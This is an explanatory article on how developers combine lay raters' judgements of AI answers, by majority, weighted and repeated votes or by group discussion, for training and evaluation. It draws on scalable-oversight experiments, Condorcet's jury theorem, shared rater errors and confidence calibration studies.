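# Combining Non-Expert Judgements of AI Answers by Voting and Group Discussion

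## What a panel of non-experts is asked to judge

Combining non-expert judgements means asking several people without specialist knowledge whether an AI system's answer is correct, then turning their replies into one verdict. Developers use these verdicts to train and test AI systems. A person who judges an answer is called a rater, though some developers also use AI models as raters. A non-expert is a rater who doesn't know enough to settle the question reliably alone. Raters who judge the same answer form a panel, and the answer they judge is called an item. An item can also be a pair of answers, in which case the panel picks the better one.

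*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which lay participants could consult an AI assistant before answering multiple-choice questions. In one question, about property law, an ageing widower sells three parcels of farmland to a development company in 1960. The deed requires any later owner who subdivides the land further to keep to lots of at least two acres, for single-family houses only. The participant had to choose whether this clause is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. The assistant answered that it was a negative covenant, which matches the answer key.

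A negative covenant is a promise not to do something, and an affirmative covenant is a promise to do something. The deed limits what owners may build but doesn't require them to build anything. A reader who doesn't know the distinction can easily mistake "two-acre lots" for a duty and conclude that the assistant was wrong. Suppose five lay raters see the question and the assistant's answer, but not the answer key, and must judge the answer "right" or "wrong".

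### From a verdict to a training signal

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge many answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the AI system so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the panel rejects the covenant answer, which is correct, training makes the system slightly less likely to give it. In an evaluation, the developer counts how many answers the panel accepts, so the same mistake makes the system look worse than it is. Accepting fluent falsehoods is probably more harmful in training than rejecting correct answers, because it rewards the system for producing falsehoods.

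Isolated mistakes matter less here than errors that many raters share. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists raters' prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning among the sources of such systematic error. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement enters at every stage of this kind of training, from choosing data to overseeing systems in use, but that researchers have examined remarkably little of how people make these judgements.

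A developer could ask a property lawyer, but may not be able to afford enough expert time to rate many thousands of answers in law, medicine and programming. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the general problem as human supervision that is scarce, limited or less capable than the system it is meant to supervise.

Extra effort by lay raters does not reliably close the gap with experts. For *GPQA*, Rein and Bowman (2023) assembled 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. The experts' score rises only to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they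 recognised in hindsight, so a single expert is not fully reliable on questions this difficult either. The problem grows with longer work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

Asking non-experts to judge AI answers is part of a larger problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues add the condition that the supervision should stay effective after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance. Many of the proposed methods give the human supervisor help from other AI systems. A panel is a simpler method that adds more people, and a developer can use it with or without AI help.

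To tell whether a method of oversight worked, someone has to know which answers are right. Bowman and colleagues address this problem with sandwiching, an approach the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which the AI system's ability falls between that of a typical person and that of an expert. Non-experts then use the method under test to try to get reliable answers, without any help from experts, including existing written material. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts score the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a far more capable system, except that here someone can find their mistakes before they cause harm.

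Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in their own experiment. They used an existing answer key instead of live experts, and participants could talk to the AI system but not retrain it. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which a panel in real use would not.

The researchers hired ten people, five for each of two tasks, and had each of them answer 100 questions unaided and 100 with the assistant. In each group, one person scored far higher unaided than the other four did on average: 84% against 57% on the exam questions that included the covenant item, and 89% against 49% on a reading task with a time limit. The researchers dropped both from the results because a person who already has the knowledge cannot stand in for someone who lacks it. "Non-expert" is therefore something to measure on the actual items, since a panel recruited as lay may well contain a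 knower, a member who has the correct answer, with good reason, before any contact with the others.

### Six arrangements and one item

The example below uses invented votes and confidence figures from five raters on the covenant item to show how the same opinions can yield different verdicts.

| Rater | Is the AI's answer right? | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 95% | A lawyer once explained a similar clause |
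| B | Right | 70% | The clause reads like a prohibition |
| C | Wrong | 60% | "Two-acre lots" sounds like a duty |
| D | Wrong | 55% | Has never heard of a negative covenant |
| E | Wrong | 55% | A guess |

With one rater, the verdict depends on who gets the item. Two of these five raters would correctly accept the answer, so a developer who picks one at random has a 40% chance of a correct verdict. A rater's solo accuracy is the share of items they judge correctly without contact with other raters.

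With **separate votes**, all five panelists vote privately. Under a majority vote, the verdict here is "wrong" by three to two, so the panel rejects a correct answer.

A **weighted vote** counts some choices more than others, based on the raters' confidence or past accuracy. Bowman and colleagues treated each person's confidence as a probability and multiplied the probabilities for each option across the panel. Applied to the table, "right" scores 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.054, and "wrong" scores 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.003. "Right" wins because D and E are close to 50% and have little influence. However, the rule is only as reliable as the raters' confidence. If C had been 99% sure that the answer was wrong, instead of 60%, the scores would be about 0.0013 for "right" and 0.0045 for "wrong", and the panel would reject the answer.

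In **repeated voting**, the raters vote privately two or more times and receive some information between rounds, which can decide the outcome. If they learn only that the count is three to two for "wrong", B might lose confidence and switch. If they also see the confidence figures, D and E might defer to A, and the second vote would go four to one the other way.

**Structured discussion** lets the raters talk under fixed rules. These might include a private vote at the start, a turn for everyone to speak, a time limit and a private vote at the end. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran text-chat sessions of roughly this type, in which a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the session after three to ten minutes. On the covenant item, A could use their turn to explain the difference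 between a limit and a duty, which might persuade D and E.

**Free discussion** has none of these rules. A might explain the point at once and settle the matter within a minute. Or C, who is talkative, might start with the two-acre duty, D and E might nod, and A might decide that a half-remembered conversation with a lawyer is not worth arguing over. Some groups, like many juries, must also reach agreement, which puts pressure on whoever is in the minority.

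AI debate is a different procedure from group discussion, despite the similar name. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so one has to defend the wrong answer, and a judge who takes no part in the argument decides between them. In a discussion among raters, people argue for what they believe, and they may all know equally little. In an AI debate on the covenant item, one system would argue for a negative covenant and the other for an affirmative one. Five raters who read the debate would still need one of the arrangements above to reach a joint verdict. Carro and colleagues used both procedures. Participants judged the question privately, read an AI debate and judged again, and some then discussed the question with others.

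### Accuracy, confidence and labour

The main measure of an arrangement is accuracy, the share of items on which the verdict matches the known answer, and the natural baseline is the accuracy of people working alone. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the four remaining participants averaged 57.2% when each answered exam questions alone without AI help, and a confidence-weighted vote of their answers reached 66.0%. They were answering the questions themselves, which is close to judging an AI's answer but not the same task.

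Percentages from different arrangements do not always measure the same thing. Carro and colleagues scored the group's decision when people voted, but each person's own judgement after a discussion, so a group score of 65% and an individual average of 62% are not directly comparable. The answer key can also contain errors. The same researchers wrote their true and false statements from specialist sources, but no expert in the field verified them.

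The second measure is confidence, which helps a developer decide which verdicts to trust and which to send to an expert. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100. Bowman and colleagues used five steps, from 25% (a pure guess among four options) to certainty, and compared the confidence at each step with the share of answers that were correct. If 39% of the answers at the 42% step are correct, that step is off by three points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps over all the steps. High confidence can be misleading. When participants had the AI assistant's help on the exam questions, the weighted votes that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

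Discussion also takes more labour per item than separate votes. Suppose a rater needs two minutes to read the covenant item and vote. Five separate votes then take ten minutes of paid time, which costs about £2.90 at £17.50 an hour, the average rate Carro and colleagues paid for their human discussion sessions. Adding a ten-minute discussion among the five raters brings the total to an hour, or £17.50, not counting the coordinator's pay. The same money would buy separate votes on six items, so a discussion has to improve the verdict a good deal to be worth the cost.

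### Questions with a correct answer and questions of value

Raters can be accurate only if the item has a correct answer. When two raters disagree about the covenant, one of them is mistaken, even if neither can tell which. The question of how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user has no such answer. If raters split three to two on it, the developer may need to know that, and a single verdict would hide the split. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point out that human values differ between people and cultures, depend on context and change over time. Disagreement that reflects these differences is not error, so no procedure for combining votes can correct it.

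Experiments that compare procedures by their accuracy therefore need factual items. Carro and colleagues, for example, used a pair of statements about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned the flights, and in the false one, it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unviable. The researchers left out subjective questions because a change of mind on one would not show that anyone's judgement had improved. Real requests often mix factual and subjective questions. "Which of these replies to a patient is better?" covers both whether the dose is correct and whether the tone is kind, so a developer who wants a verdict on the dose should ask about the dose alone.

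### The questions on the UK research agenda

AISI includes the same restriction in its problem statement. It assumes that the quality of the AI system's outputs is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately, and that the system has more expertise on the task than its raters. AISI then asks how to arrange human judgement so that training still produces good outputs.

Several of AISI's questions match the arrangements above. It asks whether training would improve if developers weighted ratings by confidence, for example by discounting a rater's unsure choices or discounting raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It also asks whether it would help to pool several people's ratings, or to let people discuss an item before they rate it, and whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth collecting fewer ratings. AISI suggests that the best policy is to decide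 quickly on very hard items as well as very easy ones, which would keep a panel from wasting time on items it cannot settle.

These are open questions. The institute cites earlier research on human groups for both pooling and discussion, and Carro and colleagues note that few experiments have tested panels of judges in AI debate. Much of the evidence on panels therefore comes from studies in which people estimated quantities, solved puzzles or answered quiz questions, with no AI system involved.

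## Counting votes cast alone

The simplest way to run a panel is to have the raters vote separately. They have no contact with one another, and each gets the same question, AI answer and reference material. If only some raters could search the web, they would be doing a different task from the others, and disagreements between the two groups would be hard to interpret.

An odd panel can't tie on a yes-or-no question, but raters drop out, so the developer should fix a tie rule before any votes come in. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, break ties at random. This is fair, but it wastes the pay of a fourth rater. If raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, the vote of four with random tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as the vote of three. Sending two-two splits to an expert makes better use of an even panel.

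### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority should be more accurate than a single voter. He considered a vote between two options, one of them correct, and made two assumptions, which *Jury theorems* calls the independence premise and the competence premise. Independence means that whether one voter is right doesn't affect another voter's chance of being right. Competence means that every voter has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half. If both hold, the majority's accuracy rises with every pair of voters added to an odd panel and approaches certainty as the panel grows.

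For an odd panel of n raters, the probability that the majority is right is:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of raters who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. With five raters who each have a solo accuracy of 0.60, exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.60³ × 0.40², or 0.346. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.60⁴ × 0.40, or 0.259, and all five with probability 0.60⁵, or 0.078. Adding these, the majority is right with probability about 0.68, eight percentage points higher than a single rater.

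At a solo accuracy of 0.40, the same sum gives about 0.32, and a larger panel does worse because its share of correct votes tends to be closer to 0.40. Five such raters produce two correct votes on average and need three, so one extra correct vote is enough. A panel of 101 produces about 40 correct votes on average and needs 51. Chance typically moves the count by about five votes either way, so the majority is correct only about 2% of the time. Abramowitz and colleagues describe Condorcet's result as resting on a knife's edge, because if raters are even slightly worse than a coin toss, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the panel grows.

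### Items that mislead most raters

Solo accuracy is an average over items, and raters may be much more accurate on some items than on others. Suppose that on 70% of the items each rater is right with probability 0.75. The other 30% are misleading items, on which most raters favour the same wrong answer and each rater is right with probability 0.25. Solo accuracy is still 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60.

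Five raters reach 0.896 on the ordinary items and only 0.104 on the misleading ones. Overall they get 0.70 × 0.896 + 0.30 × 0.104, or about 0.66, slightly less than the 0.68 in Condorcet's case. The gap widens as the panel grows:

| Panel size | Independent errors, solo accuracy 0.60 | Independent errors, solo accuracy 0.40 | 30% misleading items, solo accuracy 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
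| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

No panel in the last column can exceed 0.70. A very large panel gets every ordinary item right and every misleading item wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of ordinary items. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, derive the same ceiling from a mathematical model of animal groups. In their example, the animals follow a smell in the water to find food, and currents sometimes distort the smell for the whole group. If the distortion is bad enough to mislead most individuals, the accuracy of a very large group equals the probability that the smell is undistorted.

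The loss can be larger. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017), a review of research on human and animal groups, describes the worst case for a majority vote. Everyone knows the answer to half the questions, and just under 50% of people know the answer to each of the others. The average person is right about 75% of the time, but the majority is right only 50% of the time because the correct votes on the harder questions always fall just short.

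The raters in these examples don't talk to each other, which stops them from copying one another, but Condorcet's theorem requires statistical independence, which is a stronger condition. The review's test for independence is whether learning how one rater voted leaves the estimate for another unchanged. The 70/30 example fails this test because the chance that a second rater is right is 0.69 if the first rater is right but 0.47 if the first is wrong, since a wrong vote makes the item more likely to be a misleading one.

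A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If five raters make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 88% of the time. In the 70/30 example, it is right only 70% of the time, because raters who are all misled by the same thing also vote unanimously.

### Why raters share errors about an AI answer

The evidence on shared errors comes from research on human and animal groups in general, so applying it to fluent AI answers is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The review's example is a class of schoolchildren who all learned about mushrooms from one textbook. Asking a few of them about a mushroom is enough to predict what the rest think, and they all repeat any mistake in the book.

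The AI answer itself can be a shared source of error for a panel, like the textbook. Suppose the assistant had called the two-acre clause from the property-law question an affirmative covenant, and had explained that it "obliges owners to maintain lots of at least two acres". That explanation is wrong, but it is clear and uses the right vocabulary, and a rater who knew nothing about covenants would have no basis for rejecting it. Because all five raters would read the same persuasive explanation, their votes would not be five separate checks on it.

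Raters also share misconceptions, such as mistaking "two-acre lots" for a duty. They therefore accept false answers that agree with a misconception and reject true answers that contradict it.

Raters also often make the same mistakes because they rely on surface cues. A rater who can't judge the substance of an answer may go by its length, confident tone, tidy formatting or citations, which look the same to everyone. If these features are equally common in correct and incorrect answers, raters who rely on them will accept both kinds.

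This last pattern can make a panel less accurate than one person, because voting makes the raters' shared leniency more consistent. Suppose half of the AI's answers are correct, and each rater accepts 90% of correct answers but rejects only 30% of incorrect ones. Solo accuracy is again 0.60. A majority of five accepts 99% of correct answers but rejects only 16% of incorrect ones, so its accuracy is about 0.58.

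### Finding shared errors with known answers

A developer can't detect shared errors from agreement alone, because raters can agree just as closely when they are all wrong. The developer needs test items that an expert has already judged, mixed in with the ordinary items so that raters don't treat them differently.

Suppose five raters judge 200 such items, and their solo accuracy is 0.60. The developer then counts how many raters got each item right. The expected counts below are rounded.

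| Raters who were right | Items expected if errors are independent | Items expected in the 70/30 example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 | 15 | 26 |
| 2 | 46 | 28 |
| 3 | 69 | 42 |
| 4 | 52 | 56 |
| 5 | 16 | 33 |

If the raters' errors were independent, the whole panel should fail on about two items. If it fails on 14, the raters share errors, and reading those 14 items will often reveal the cause, such as a legal term that everyone misunderstands or a style of answer that everyone trusts. The same data can be used to measure the panel's actual accuracy, which is a better guide than the accuracy Condorcet's formula predicts from the raters' solo accuracy.

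It also helps to score correct and incorrect AI answers separately. In the example of the lenient raters, the overall figure of 0.60 looks unremarkable, but they judge 90% of correct answers and only 30% of incorrect ones accurately, so they accept too much. A majority is then the wrong threshold. The review illustrates this with animals watching for predators. If each animal never raises a false alarm but notices an approaching predator only 40% of the time, most of the herd will usually see nothing. A majority vote would ignore the few that notice, whereas real herds flee when only one or a few animals start to run.

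Lay raters sometimes object to correct answers, so one objection is usually not enough reason to reject an answer. In the lenient example, rejecting an answer whenever any of the five raters objects would raise accuracy from 0.58 to 0.71, but the panel would reject 41% of the correct answers. Requiring two objections gives an accuracy of 0.70 and rejects only 8% of the correct answers, while catching 47% of the incorrect ones. Each rater still has one vote under these rules. Giving the more accurate raters extra weight is a separate change, and shared errors also limit how much it can help.

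More elaborate models estimate which raters tend to vote alike. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) presents one for settings such as a hospital with five radiologists, where asking all five about every X-ray is too expensive. The model learns how the experts' votes are correlated and predicts the majority verdict from fewer votes. Because it treats the experts' verdict as the truth, it can't reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes.

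### How crowds did on 1,000 questions

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, ran one of the largest tests of people voting separately. They asked 20 questions in each of 50 domains, including national flags, dog breeds, logic puzzles, the prices of products and whether a news story about a US election was real. The 1,707 participants were paid online workers in the United States. The researchers told them not to use outside materials and put a timer on each question. Some participants saw other people's answers first, but the results here come from the group that saw none. On average, more than 100 people in that group answered each question.

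For multiple-choice questions, the crowd's answer was the option with the most votes, even without a majority. It was correct on 72% of these questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. For numerical questions, the crowd's answer was the median.

The researchers also ranked the crowd against its own members. On single questions, its average rank was the 66th percentile for numerical answers and the 60th for multiple choice. Ties partly explain why these ranks seem modest. If 60% of people pick the correct option, a correct crowd ties with all of them and ranks at about the 70th percentile, even though it could not have done better.

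Over a domain of 20 questions, the crowd rose to the 86th percentile for numerical answers and the 87th for multiple choice. Even the best individuals did badly on some questions, while the crowd was more consistent. The crowd rose more in domains where expertise varied less. For retail prices, hardly anyone was reliably better than the rest, and the crowd ranked 32 points higher over the domain than on single questions. For country populations, the crowd gained only 13 points because some people did well throughout and it couldn't beat them.

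For a developer, the 28% of multiple-choice questions that the crowd got wrong matter most. Each had more than 100 votes, so chance in who answered can explain only some of these failures, mainly the close ones. On most of the others, a larger crowd would probably have chosen the same wrong answer. This fits the ceiling in the 70/30 example, but the 28% can't be carried over to AI answers. Participants answered the questions themselves, the students who compiled the questions did not choose them to resemble an AI system's mistakes, and nobody gave participants a persuasive wrong answer to read.

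### How large a panel should be

Because raters share errors, extra raters soon add little. The review describes an experiment in which many people took the same 50-question IQ test and the researchers scored their combined answers. A majority vote of 15 people scored about 115. The gains levelled off at around 30 people, and a vote of 100 people scored only 120, even though a group of that size very probably included a few individuals who scored above 135.

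Depending on the items, accuracy either levels off or falls as a panel grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's independence premise with a more realistic one and prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The same happens in the 70/30 example, where each increase in panel size raises accuracy slightly but never above 0.70.

Kao and Couzin show how the opposite can happen. In another of their models, each individual relies either on a cue it observes separately or on a cue that looks the same to everyone. Suppose each rater on a panel has a 60% chance of checking the substance of an answer, which leads to the right verdict 75% of the time, and otherwise goes by the answer's tone, which is right half the time. One rater alone is right 65% of the time, and five are right about 69% of the time. But when the tone is misleading, only 45% of raters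 (0.60 × 0.75) can be expected to reach the right verdict, so a very large panel is right only when the tone points the right way. Accuracy falls to about 58% with 101 raters and approaches 50% as the panel grows further. Small panels do better because they sometimes contain, by chance, a majority who checked the substance and got it right.

In this model, larger groups were reliably better in only 31% of the combinations of cue reliability and behaviour that Kao and Couzin considered. That figure is a share of mathematical possibilities, so it doesn't measure how often real panels of raters meet such conditions.

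Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used simulations and mathematics to study why real committees rarely have more than 40 members. They explain it by the mixture of easy and surprisingly difficult tasks that committees face without knowing in advance which is coming. The abstract of the 2018 journal version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), gives elections with surprising outcomes as an example of the difficult tasks.

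Small panels do best when individuals are right well over half the time on easy items and slightly less than half the time on difficult ones, provided that easy items are common enough. A few votes are then enough to get almost every easy item right, and further votes mainly push the panel's accuracy on difficult items towards zero. In the lecture slides *Social learning strategies Collective problem solving*, Galesic (2017) reports this pattern in existing data on elections, medicine, economics and general knowledge. On the general-knowledge questions, individuals got 86% of easy items and 38% of difficult ones right.

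With those figures, if 60% of a developer's items were easy and the rest difficult, a single rater would have an accuracy of about 0.67 and a panel of five about 0.70. Accuracy would drop to 0.69 with nine raters and to 0.64 with 25, which is worse than one rater. Galesic concludes that a team of five to nine can match or beat a larger one where surprising mistakes are possible. The Santa Fe Institute, where she is a professor, puts the best size at around five to seven.

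These sizes come from models fitted to human decisions, and the best number for a given set of AI answers could be different. The developer can find that number by drawing random panels of three, five, seven and nine raters from a larger pool and comparing their scores on the test items. If accuracy levels off at five raters, money for 25 votes is better spent on five votes for each of five items than on 25 votes for one item.

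## Giving some votes more weight than others

A majority vote gives a careful rater no more influence than a guesser. Weighting the votes can correct this if the developer can tell the two apart. The most useful information is each rater's accuracy on items with known answers. Without such items, a developer can look at how often raters agree with one another, ask them how confident they are, or ask them how they expect others to vote.

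### Weights from known accuracy

Suppose a panel has one rater with a solo accuracy of 0.90 and five with 0.60, and all six make their mistakes independently. The strong rater accepts an AI answer and the other five reject it. The probability that the strong rater is right and the other five are wrong is 0.90 × 0.40⁵, or about 0.0092. The probability that the strong rater is wrong and the other five are right is 0.10 × 0.60⁵, or about 0.0078. The first case is more likely, so the panel should accept the answer. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the general rule by pairing cases in the same way. Any split among the raters fits two opposite patterns of right and wrong votes, and the best rule always chooses the more probable pattern.

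Logarithms turn these products into sums, so that each rater has a fixed weight:

w = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the rater's solo accuracy and the logarithm is natural. The developer adds up the weights on each side, and the larger total wins. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this rule is optimal if errors are independent and the developer knows each rater's true accuracy. A rater at 0.90 has a weight of 2.20 and a rater at 0.60 has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker raters have a combined weight of 2.03 and lose to the strong rater, but six have 2.43 and win. Comparing only these totals assumes that correct and incorrect AI answers are equally common. If 80% of the answers are correct, the developer should add log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to the "right" side.

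On the panel of six, a majority vote with random tie-breaking would be right about 77% of the time, and the weighted vote 90%. The weighted vote is only as accurate as the strong rater alone, because the other five can never outvote that rater. Adding a sixth weak rater raises the panel's accuracy only to 90.1%. A developer who finds a rater this strong should probably give them more items to judge alone.

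A rater's acceptances and rejections can also need different weights. The lenient raters in the earlier example accept 90% of correct answers but also 70% of incorrect ones, so an acceptance gets a weight of only log(0.90/0.70), or 0.25, while a rejection gets log(0.30/0.10), or 1.10. One objection therefore slightly outweighs four acceptances, which is why that panel did best when it rejected every answer that drew an objection.

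In practice, the developer has only an estimate of each rater's accuracy. With 20 test items, a rater whose true accuracy is 0.75 has about a 9% chance of getting at least 18 right. The developer would then give that rater a weight of 2.20 or more instead of 1.10. A perfect score produces an infinite weight. A rater whose true accuracy is 0.90 has a 12% chance of getting one. A common remedy is to add one right and one wrong answer to each rater's tally. Twenty out of 20 then becomes 21 out of 22, which gives a weight of 3.04.

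Raters who do worse than a coin toss get negative weights. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that this amounts to reversing their votes, and warns that mathematically optimal weights can cause problems in practice. A rater might score 0.40 on a test with many misleading items but still be good at ordinary ones. Reversing that rater's votes on ordinary items would do harm, so it is safer to set negative weights to zero.

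### Weights from agreement among raters

Without known answers, a developer can use the panel's own verdicts as a provisional answer key. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a related idea, in which judges estimate each expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. The best-known method of this type comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It has four steps:

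1. Take the majority verdict on each item as the provisional answer.
2. Score each rater against these answers to estimate their error rates.
3. Turn the error rates into weights and work out new answers from the weighted votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm verdicts, and estimates separate error rates for correct and incorrect items. The invented example below leaves out both. Five new raters, V to Z, judge six AI answers. V and W are right every time, while X, Y and Z are each right on three of the six.

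| Item | V | W | X | Y | Z | Majority verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 3 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 4 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
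| 6 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The majority is wrong only on item 6. V and W each match the majority verdict on five of the six items, and X, Y and Z each match it on four. The developer adds one right and one wrong answer to each tally, which gives estimated accuracies of 0.75 for V and W and 0.625 for the others, and weights of 1.10 and 0.51. On item 6, V and W now have a combined weight of 2.20, against 1.53 for the other three, so the verdict changes to "reject", which is correct. In the next round, V and W match all six verdicts and the others match three, so the weights of X, Y and Z drop to zero. The verdicts no longer change, and the procedure stops with every item right.

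Now suppose that X, Y and Z learned the subject from the same faulty summary. Each is still right on three of the six items, but all three are wrong together on items 4, 5 and 6. They form the majority on every item, so they score six out of six against the provisional answers, while V and W, who know the subject, score three. Each of the three misinformed raters therefore gets a weight of 1.95, and V and W get zero, as if they were guessing. No verdict changes in the next round, so the procedure stops with half the items wrong.

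*Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, by Meir, Amir and colleagues, explains why agreement is still often a good guide to accuracy. Accurate raters agree with each other because they give the correct answer, while inaccurate raters tend to make different mistakes. For yes-or-no items with independent errors, the paper derives a rater's expected rate of disagreement with the others as m + (1 − 2m)f, where m is the average error rate in the pool and f is the rater's own. If the average error rate is 0.20, a rater who is wrong 10% of the time will disagree with the others on 26% of items on average, and one who is wrong 40% of the time will disagree on 44%. If the average error rate is 0.40, the same two raters will disagree on 42% and 48%. Because this gap is smaller, weak panels need many more items before agreement can separate good raters from poor ones.

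Meir and colleagues also show how the method fails when most people make the same mistake. In their example, people rank three options whose correct order is a, b, c, but nearly everyone answers a, c, b. One person answers b, a, c, swapping only the first two options, and another answers c, b, a, which is completely backwards. Both disagree with the crowd on two of the three pairs, so they get the same agreement score.

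### Scoring AI answers against weighted human answers

*Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* presents AQER, a program that uses similar repeated weighting to evaluate AI systems. Workers write their own short answers to factual questions instead of judging the AI's answers. A language model turns each worker's answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar vectors. AQER averages the vectors for each question to get a stand-in for the correct answer. It scores each worker by how close their answers are to the stand-ins, recalculates the averages with more weight on the high scorers, and repeats until the weights settle. AQER then scores each AI answer by how close it is to the final stand-in.

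The researchers recruited two groups of 40 online workers. Each group read two short Wikipedia extracts and answered 15 questions without being able to look back at the text. AQER's scores for the workers had correlations of 0.950 and 0.915 with human evaluators' grades, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of this agreement came from averaging the answers, since the correlations were 0.939 and 0.898 with equal weights.

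The test on AI answers used four language models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5, and random panels of 5, 10 or 15 workers. At every panel size, AQER's scores matched the human grades more closely than the other methods' scores did. This is direct evidence about judging AI outputs, but the models are now old and the online workers had just read the facts they needed. Lay people who had to classify the covenant from memory might write mostly wrong answers, and their average would be a poor standard for judging the AI.

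Workers who write their own answers first can't all fall for the same persuasive explanation from the AI, but they can still share misconceptions. In a simulation with 30 workers, half of them weak, AQER graded workers well until the correlation among the weak workers' answers reached 0.70, when its performance fell sharply. In another, it became noticeably worse once more than about 30% of workers had the same bias. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes such a bias as very uncommon unless workers coordinate an attack. That seems too optimistic for lay raters, who can all misunderstand a legal term without coordinating. Replacing the workers with AI models could make the problem worse, since the researchers expect models trained on the same data to be less independent.

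### Weights from stated confidence

Asking raters for a probability takes little extra time and requires no known answers at first. Weighting votes by these probabilities helps if raters are well calibrated, meaning they are right about 90% of the time when they say 90%.

Different ways of combining the probabilities can give very different levels of confidence. In the covenant example, the five raters put the chance that the AI was right at 95%, 70%, 40%, 45% and 45%. The plain average is 59%. Converting each probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and averaging those gives 64%. Adding the log-odds instead gives 95%. This is equivalent to the multiplication rule that Bowman and colleagues used, and it treats each rater's judgement as separate evidence. All three methods lead to accepting the answer, but a developer who sends uncertain verdicts to an expert might send this one at 59%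 and not at 95%.

The largest comparison of these methods is *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 376 people in the United States judged the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to click on a scale from 0% to 100% to show how likely they thought it was to be true. The study didn't involve AI, but deciding whether a written claim is true resembles judging a short AI answer.

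| Way of combining the ratings | Ratings per claim | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rating picked at random | 1 | 62% |
| Majority vote | 10 or more | 70% |
| Average probability | 100 | 75% |
| Average log-odds | 50 or more | 77% |
| Average log-odds, after calibrating each person | 50 or more | 82% |
| Model of each person's ratings, without known answers | 50 or more | 83% |

Weighting votes by confidence alone raised accuracy from about 70% to 77%. Correcting each person's ratings raised it further. The researchers used 600 claims with known answers to estimate the factor by which each person exaggerated, then divided that person's log-odds by it. With a factor of 2, a rating of 90% becomes 75%. People whose ratings were unrelated to the truth ended up with no influence. Applying a single correction to the whole group gave no improvement, so the benefit came from adjusting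 for differences between people.

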